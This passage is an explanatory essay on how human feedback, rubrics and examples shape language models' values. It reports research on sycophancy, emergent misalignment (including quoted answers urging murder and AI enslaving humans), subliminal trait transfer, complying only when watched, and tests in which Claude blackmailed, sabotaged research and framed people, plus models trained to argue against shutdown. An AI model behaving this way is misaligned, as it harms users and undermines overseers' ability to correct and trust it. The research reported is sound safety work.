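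Judges also seldom practise the craft in front of the learner. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, it hired about 40 contractors, who ranked the model's answers and also wrote sample answers, which demonstrated only the finished text. Many judges are like Collins's middleman, who advised people about a laser he had never built. Their job is easier than his, though, because they only have to recognise a good answer, which they can do without being able to write one.

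A learner can therefore get a standard from the diner but has to get the method somewhere else. The formula for the fourth step has the same consequence, because training multiplies the original model's probabilities, and an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. Like training on checkable answers, feedback selects among things the model could already do, which would not be enough for an apprentice who starts out unable to whisk.

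Most judges also follow written guidelines about what counts as a good answer. If they applied the guidelines mechanically, the model would be learning a rulebook inefficiently from examples, like Kambhampati's employee who won't read the manual. But they have to decide what a word like "helpful" means for a particular request, so their feedback also reflects some of their own judgement.

Developers combine the choices of many people. If three in four judges prefer recipe A to recipe B, every judge may be slightly unsure, or three may be certain while the fourth strongly disagrees. The reward model learns the same difference of 1.1 between the recipes' scores in both cases. If half the judges love a sharp hollandaise and the other half a mild one, the two sauces get equal scores, although a pupil of any one judge would have learned a definite style. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one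 another only about 73 per cent of the time. Combining judgements also has an advantage, because a pupil who uncritically follows one master picks up his bad habits, which other judges might have outvoted.

### Whether the order of learning matters

Collins makes a different objection in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Sociology of Knowledge* (2024). Children are socialised first, learning what is acceptable from the people who bring them up, whereas a language model absorbs the internet first and people socialise it only afterwards, by correcting what it says. Collins thinks this is why models could produce fabrications as fluently as facts. He allows that future models might acquire something like a child's early socialisation if they came to understand speech and recognise objects well enough. Until then, he wants people to watch who socialises the models and to beware of models socialising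 people.

An apprentice cook knows a great deal about other people before his training begins. He can tell whether the head cook is angry or joking, and he knows that somebody is going to eat the sauce. A model also has some of this kind of knowledge before feedback begins, because the text it has learned from is full of people praising, blaming and advising one another. OpenAI's judges preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, which had been trained with human feedback, to those of GPT-3, which had not, although GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many weights. The small model had evidently learned enough from text to give useful answers, and feedback made it give them more often.

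Reading about blame is still different from being blamed. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it for producing a plausible falsehood whenever somebody wrote one. People correct the model only later, and they see only a tiny sample of what it can say.

### Learning what pleases the judge

A pupil who depends on his master's approval may learn to please him rather than to cook. In language models this is called sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Sharma and colleagues that judges are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful the answers are.

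Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake one time in five, and three judges in four prefer the answer that agrees. The difference in scores is again ln 3. Training raises the rate of agreement from 20 per cent to 43 per cent with β = 1, and to 69 per cent with β = 2.

A mild general preference for agreement among judges may not be enough to make training increase agreement. Suppose a model has one way of agreeing with a mistake and ten equally common ways of correcting it. Judges prefer the agreement to each of nine corrections 60 per cent of the time, but 99 per cent of them prefer the tenth correction, which is unusually clear. Agreement then scores about 0.4 higher than each of the nine and about 4.6 lower than the tenth. The tenth raises the average score for corrections slightly above the score for agreement, so training reduces agreement.

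Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made the model more sycophantic on questions where the scores favoured agreement and less sycophantic where they favoured correction.

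More choices by the same biased judges wouldn't remove sycophancy, but for most of Shapira and colleagues' questions, the comparisons had taught the reward models to score true answers higher. That result counts against the claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that sycophancy is a structural feature of asking people which answer is better. The paper's argument is that a comparison loses much of what a judge values, but agreement survives because it is an easy surface cue, and no amount of preference data can remove the problem.

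In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users who give these ratings are judging answers to their own questions, as if customers trained a kitchen apprentice in the cook's absence. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings make sycophancy worse, because someone who shares a misconception will prefer the answer that confirms it, but they haven't tested the idea.

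Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its formal tests and a trial with users looked good, and later called this the wrong decision. None of the formal tests measured sycophancy. The testers had noticed something they couldn't yet measure, as Oakeshott would expect of experienced people.

Human apprentices also flatter vain masters, but an apprentice cook can judge a sauce by tasting it, and he may care about becoming a good cook whatever his master thinks. In this stage of training, the model's weights change only in response to the score.

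Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, and work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty replaces part of the judges' taste with a rule. For the model that starts by agreeing one time in five, the smallest penalty is ln 3, which exactly cancels the judges' bias and leaves the rate at 20 per cent. Developers need a program that detects agreement to apply the penalty, and Shapira and colleagues accept that any such program will make mistakes because people often imply agreement without stating it.

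### Writing the judgement down

Since 2025, researchers have replaced much more of that taste with rules. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work, which uses rubrics, or explicit lists of criteria for judging an answer. A rubric for a question about a child's fever might give points for asking the child's age and for naming the symptoms that need a doctor. Usually a language model checks each criterion, and a program combines the results into a score for training.

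Training with rubrics extends the trial-and-error methods that work for mathematics to subjects where no program can check the answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. Compared with models trained on overall ratings from a language model, their best version scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and up to 7 per cent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They did not compare it with models trained on human choices. HealthBench also scores answers using rubrics, written by physicians, which may have given models trained on rubrics an advantage. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, use subject-matter experts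 to guide the rubrics for training AI agents.

Chen and colleagues describe the history of rubrics as a process of turning tacit notions of quality into explicit dimensions. Polanyi's view of expert taste allows for this. In a passage that LSE quotes, he says that connoisseurship survives in science and technology only where nobody has managed to replace it with a measurable grading. Researchers can measure how much a rubric misses.

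Chen and colleagues used a test called JudgmentBench to compare two ways of ranking pieces of legal work by quality. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the true order and 0 means no relation to it, comparing pieces in pairs scored 0.908 and grading them with a rubric scored 0.150. This is one benchmark in one profession, but it is about the clearest evidence available that expert judgement can contain a standard that the experts' criteria leave out.

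Rubrics seem to work worst for high-quality answers. According to Chen and colleagues, they separate poor answers from acceptable ones quite well, but not good answers from excellent ones. Oakeshott's examples of practical knowledge, such as writing a great sonnet, also involve excellent work.

Somebody still has to apply the criteria. Ryle's stupid chess player knows the maxims but can't apply them intelligently, and language models have similar trouble with rubrics. Models used as judges change their verdicts when researchers reword a rubric, and models that have only learned to predict text don't benefit from one at all. The survey also cites a proof that any fixed list of criteria fails to predict some standard of quality. But the proof allows any standard, including absurd ones, so it doesn't show that a list for judging hollandaise must fail.

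The quality of a rubric depends heavily on who wrote it. A good one comes from people who already know what matters, much as a good cookery book comes from somebody who can cook. On 1,147 difficult comparisons, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved the judging models' accuracy by an average of 27 per cent. The model-written rubrics concentrated on features such as length and format and neglected whether the advice was feasible or safe. In another test, carelessly generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6 per cent without a rubric to 42.9 per cent.

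Training on a rubric turns part of the judges' practical knowledge into technical knowledge, and the model gets no reward for qualities the rubric omits. The model may still acquire more than a list of rules, because it learns whatever produces answers that meet the criteria, and some of that may be as hard to state as the judges' taste.

A stored set of judgements also goes out of date. Once a model regularly meets every criterion, its answers all get the same score, and the scores no longer help it learn. Researchers therefore revise rubrics during training, and one method finds new criteria by comparing the model's current answers with those of a reference model. The comparison comes before the written rule, which is the order Oakeshott described. A learner whose success depends on judgement therefore seems to need continuing contact with a judge. But in much of this work the judge is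 another language model, or even the same one, and it isn't yet clear how long a model can keep learning this way before it needs a person to tell it that something feels off.

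## Teaching values by example

A tactful person often notices that a joke has gone too far before she can name a rule it broke. If moral competence is practical knowledge of this kind, nobody can write it all down, and a machine with only a list of principles will misapply them, much as Ryle's stupid chess player misapplied his maxims. "Tell the truth" doesn't settle what to tell a frightened child, and a special rule for frightened children would need its own exceptions. In a later essay, "The Tower of Babel", Oakeshott said that children learn to behave well by living among people who habitually do, the way they learn their native language. The hope is that a network could learn from enough examples of decent conduct what no list of principles would convey.

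Teaching values by example works only if people's conduct reveals the values behind it and training passes on those values rather than something else in the examples.

### Two aims behind one sauce

Inverse reinforcement learning is the most direct attempt to infer values from behavior. It searches for a reward that would explain observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behavior that scores well. In one of the first papers on the method, published in 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell looked for the reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If a driver always slows down outside a school, for example, a program might infer that she values children's safety more than the time she loses. Unlike a program that only copies her movements, it could then pursue her goal in a town where she had never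 driven.

Many different reward functions can explain the same behavior. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every score doesn't change which choices score highest, and some of it shrinks as the program observes the driver in more places. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a worse ambiguity, which arises because people make mistakes. To explain what someone does, a program has to infer both what she wants and how well she pursues it.

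Suppose a cook can serve a guest either hollandaise or tomato sauce, and the guest is allergic to eggs. Let the reward R measure the guest's health, so that tomato sauce scores +1 and hollandaise −1. The cook serves hollandaise. Two explanations fit:

- **A good aim pursued badly:** her reward is R, but she picks the option with the lowest score.
- **A bad aim pursued well:** her reward is −R, which gives hollandaise +1 and tomato sauce −1, and she picks the option with the highest score.

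Watching more dinners won't show which explanation is right, because both always predict the same dish. Call a method of choosing a planner, and let p be the planner that picks the option with the highest score and −p the one that picks the lowest. Reversing the planner has the same effect as reversing the scores, so (−p)(R) = p(−R) for every set of options. But a machine that adopts the cook's aim and pursues it competently will serve tomato sauce if that aim is R, and keep making guests ill if it is −R.

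Most people would guess that the cook forgot the allergy. An observer could remind her and see whether she changes the sauce. If she does, he can conclude that she meant well, but only if he assumes that people who know the facts usually choose what they want.

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here, because reversing both the aim and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to a computer program. A program that just lists what the cook does, without any aim, can be simpler still. A realistic account of her is probably longer than either, since it has to describe how she forgets and what her biases are. Yet people often agree about one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and how they go wrong, and that nobody can derive these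 assumptions from observation alone.

This doesn't rule out learning values from examples, but the learner must bring some prior knowledge or assumptions to them. An apprentice brings what he has absorbed from growing up among other people. A language model may get a substitute from text, where people constantly explain one another's conduct and "she forgot" is a much more common explanation than "she meant to help him by poisoning him". Accepting those explanations as true is a further assumption, though a reasonable one. Oakeshott would have expected the learner to need something beyond the examples, since he thought nobody could learn even the rules of a game without already knowing something.

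Feedback is similarly ambiguous. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a single recorded preference might have several unrelated or even conflicting reasons behind it. A judge who prefers the tomato sauce may be thinking of the allergy or of the fish.

Good conduct can also depend on whether anyone might notice. An apprentice who washes his hands only when the head cook might notice looks the same to her as one who always washes them, and he saves time whenever she misses a lapse. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training has this problem with every norm, because its records can't distinguish a model that always complies from one that complies only where somebody would notice. Training on demonstrations doesn't reward hidden violations in the same way, but demonstrations contain no information about unnoticed conduct either. The paper concludes that training cannot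 instil norms. That conclusion is too strong, because the records are consistent with both habits, and which one a network learns depends on how it generalises, as it did for the two roasting programs. Developers can't tell from the records which habit they have produced, but it might still be the good one.

### Bad code and broader misconduct

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Experiments with it show how much a model can learn beyond what the examples demonstrate. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with a reply whose code had a security flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects.

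According to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 80 per cent of the time, as it was trained to do. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) reports that it also gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 20 per cent of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. It told someone who was fed up with her husband that having him killed could be a fresh start. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that when a researcher asked for philosophical thoughts, the model answered that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

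*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that didn't produce the effect: fine-tuning on secure code, and fine-tuning on insecure code that the requests presented as educational. The second is more informative, because supplying flawed code for a lesson is helpful, while slipping it into a customer's program is harmful. What the network learned apparently depended on the aim the code implied as well as on the flaws.

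Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any one subject caused broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct answers didn't. A model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

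The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which gives the model no bad answers to copy. A grader gave the model's own answers higher scores when they were inaccurate. Misalignment increased here too, so a narrow standard of success can have the same effect as narrow examples.

Fine-tuning on text written by people produced broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Most of the striking results come from data that other models were instructed to write, which may be much more uniform than a human teacher's lapses.

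### Absorbed character or statistical side effect

One interpretation of these experiments is that the network absorbs a character from the examples. A person who deliberately sells faulty work is likely to be dishonest in other ways, and a network trained on text about such people would learn that these traits go together. Training it further on one of the traits might then produce the others.

Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside GPT-4o. They separated its internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They called the most important one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that researchers can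 extract a similar representation before any harmful fine-tuning. Bad examples may therefore activate a pattern that the network had already learned from human text.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared training on wrong advice with training on answers that displayed an evil character. In two smaller models, the evil answers caused far more misalignment than the wrong advice, which caused almost none. The wrong advice lowered scores on a general knowledge test, but the evil answers barely changed them, so the misconduct didn't come from a loss of ability. The spread of misconduct to other subjects is more interesting than the misconduct itself, which is expected when a model copies malicious answers. However, this spread was weaker for the evil character than for flattery or confident fabrication.

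In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) prefer a statistical explanation. They measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. The closer a question was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking.

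The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. They also tried to remove misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice by deleting an associated pattern of internal activity. Deleting the model's own pattern reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but deleting the corresponding pattern found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3 per cent. Deleting the second pattern should not have increased misaligned answers if both models had acquired the same evil character.

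Even adding a few random tokens to the end of a question, without changing its meaning, could change the answer a great deal. Evilness scores for the same question varied by 50 to 75 points out of 100, depending on the tokens.

Neither interpretation fits all the evidence. A purely superficial side effect wouldn't explain why the insecure code was harmless when presented as educational. But people don't usually become cruel when somebody adds a stray word to a question, and their characters are hard to reform, whereas Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with 200 harmless examples. The network seems to acquire a disposition broad enough to affect its behavior across subjects, but much more dependent on wording and format than a person's character. Teaching values by example requires that breadth, but the same experiments suggest that good examples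 might not produce a much steadier disposition.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Also in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated one of their experiments.

1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, and then had it continue sequences of random numbers.
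2. They discarded any output that didn't consist of correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000 sequences.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on those sequences. A control student learned from numbers written by a copy with no special instruction.
4. They asked both students to name their favourite animal.

In many cases, the students named the teacher's favourite animal much more frequently than the controls did, though the data never mentioned animals. The effect also occurred with politicians. One control named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78 per cent. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5.

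Among three models with publicly available weights, the effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Preferences transferred less well through chess moves than through numbers. Qwen students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 traits and found that related traits tended to transfer together, even where individual results were erratic.

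Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace the effect to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a popular shortcut that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of additions to them. Subliminal learning was strongest when this set was of moderate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. When the teacher model favoured wolves, a Qwen student named them about 50 per cent of the time under the instructions it had seen in training, but only 13 per cent of the time without those instructions. An untrained model named wolves 9 per cent of the time.

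The replication by van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, so it doesn't count against this explanation. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned their main models through an OpenAI service whose procedure isn't public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the explanation also applies to those results.

"Statistical side effect" seems the right description here, because no human pupil could learn to love wolves from a page of numbers, and the student model doesn't need to recover any aim behind them. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect occurs most consistently when teacher and student come from the same model, although some transfer between different models is possible if the training questions cover enough subjects. Human writers don't share a network's starting weights, so they are unlikely to pass on their traits in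 this way. But developers now have models write many of the examples that teach values, and checking those examples for bad content may not be enough to prevent unwanted traits from being passed on.

Letting a model learn from its own work may not keep out another model's traits either. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students only on their own outputs, which another model with a hidden trait had scored. The students acquired the trait in 17 of the 46 valid experiments.

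### Examples with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared training on examples of good conduct with training on examples that also give reasons for it. They started from a known failure. In fictional tests where misconduct served its goal, Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in 22 per cent of trials on average.

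They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. Misconduct fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new conversations with an instruction to think carefully about ethics and openness, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still behaved well in these examples, but more often discussed why. Training on the best version reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent.

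A different set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked at least as well with far less text. One model drafted the assistant's replies and then rewrote them using Anthropic's written constitution for Claude. A model trained on the drafts had a misconduct rate of 19 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for one trained on the rewritten replies. The second model also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

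de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea outside Anthropic with a habit that has no moral content. They trained a small model on mathematical answers in which the final result always appeared in a box, and then asked it about other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3 per cent of its answers. When each training example began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the rate rose to 94.5 per cent.

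But a neutral sentence saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems raised the rate to 62.5 per cent. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain this. Other filler sentences raised it less, and none raised it as much as stating the policy did, but some of the benefit evidently came from something other than a reason. The policy sentence may also work through simple consistency, since a model that has just written that it boxes its answers tends to go on to box them.

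They also trained models to argue against being shut down. Training on replies that explained why the model's continued operation mattered produced the strongest resistance in new scenarios. Including reasons in training examples can therefore make a habit generalize more, whether the habit is good or bad.

These results count against the simplest version of the hope, in which a model needs only enough examples of people behaving well. This may be because the same conduct can have different explanations. An assistant that doesn't blackmail an engineer might care about his privacy, or it might have ignored the opportunity. A stated reason rules out some of these explanations. Oakeshott accepted that an education in moral habit doesn't equip people to explain their conduct by principles, but this seems a more serious weakness in a model than he thought it was in a person.

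The results don't clearly support the rationalists either, because nobody in these experiments gave the model only a list of principles to apply. Kutasov and colleagues mostly taught reasons through worked cases, in which an assistant weighed the considerations in a particular situation, and they think that principles and demonstrations work best together. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably, which included how the characters reached their decisions. With a large set of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. A master teaches in a similar way when he explains himself while he works and tells stories about other people in the trade.

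The evidence also comes from a company studying its own models with tests it designed. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* adds that reasoning about a norm is another behaviour that training can reward, so such reasoning doesn't prove that the norm guides what the model does. Kutasov and colleagues measured what the models did as well as what they wrote about ethics, but only in scenarios that a tester had thought of.

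### A community's judgements at one date

A network that learned a community's values perfectly would learn its vices along with its virtues. Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from a large collection of moral judgements by people in the United States. In a 2025 journal article, Liwei Jiang and colleagues report that it judged new situations better than ordinary language models, but that it had learned little about other cultures and reproduced social biases. When the institute put an early version online in 2021, users found that they could sometimes get it to approve of an act it had disapproved of by adding that the act would make everyone happy.

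Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude's bad behavior in the blackmail test came from fiction. They think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does, with an AI that turns on people. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

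Written principles don't avoid this problem, since the people who write them belong to the same community. A tradition also includes its own critics, so a network trained on a wide range of text learns from abolitionists as well as slave owners. But the text doesn't show which of them to imitate. Someone has to choose the examples, using values the learner doesn't yet have. A parent has the same responsibility, though her child will also meet other people who disagree with her.

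Practitioners also keep revising their practice, while a model's weights stay fixed after training. Some cooks who learned to boil lobsters alive now stun them first because they believe lobsters can suffer. A model trained on older kitchen writing would learn the earlier habit. It could follow a new instruction to stun lobsters, but it might not apply the same concern to crabs unless it had also learned why cooks changed their minds.

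Retraining a model may erase things its developers wanted to keep, whereas learning a new recipe doesn't usually make a person less honest. De la Fuente and Conmy took a model that someone else had trained to be less self-interested, using examples written from a philosophical outlook, and trained it further on harmless, unrelated material. At the worst point, it had lost 88 per cent of its improvement on tests of blackmail-like misconduct. A second model, which had studied documents about the outlook before seeing the examples, lost at most 39 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference is only suggestive.

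Reliability remains a problem even for norms that people can state easily, such as the rule against blackmail, which Claude Sonnet 4 broke in tests. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this largely to gaps in its safety training, which consisted mostly of feedback on chat conversations and included almost no cases in which the model used software tools on its own. The failure shows that a norm much simpler than tact may not carry over from talk to action in a model, whereas an apprentice who would advise a friend against blackmail doesn't usually need separate lessons to refrain from it himself. It doesn't show that examples in particular are a bad way to teach, because the training relied mainly on feedback. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, never misbehaved in these tests, but Kutasov and colleagues accept that they can't rule out harmful conduct in untested situations.
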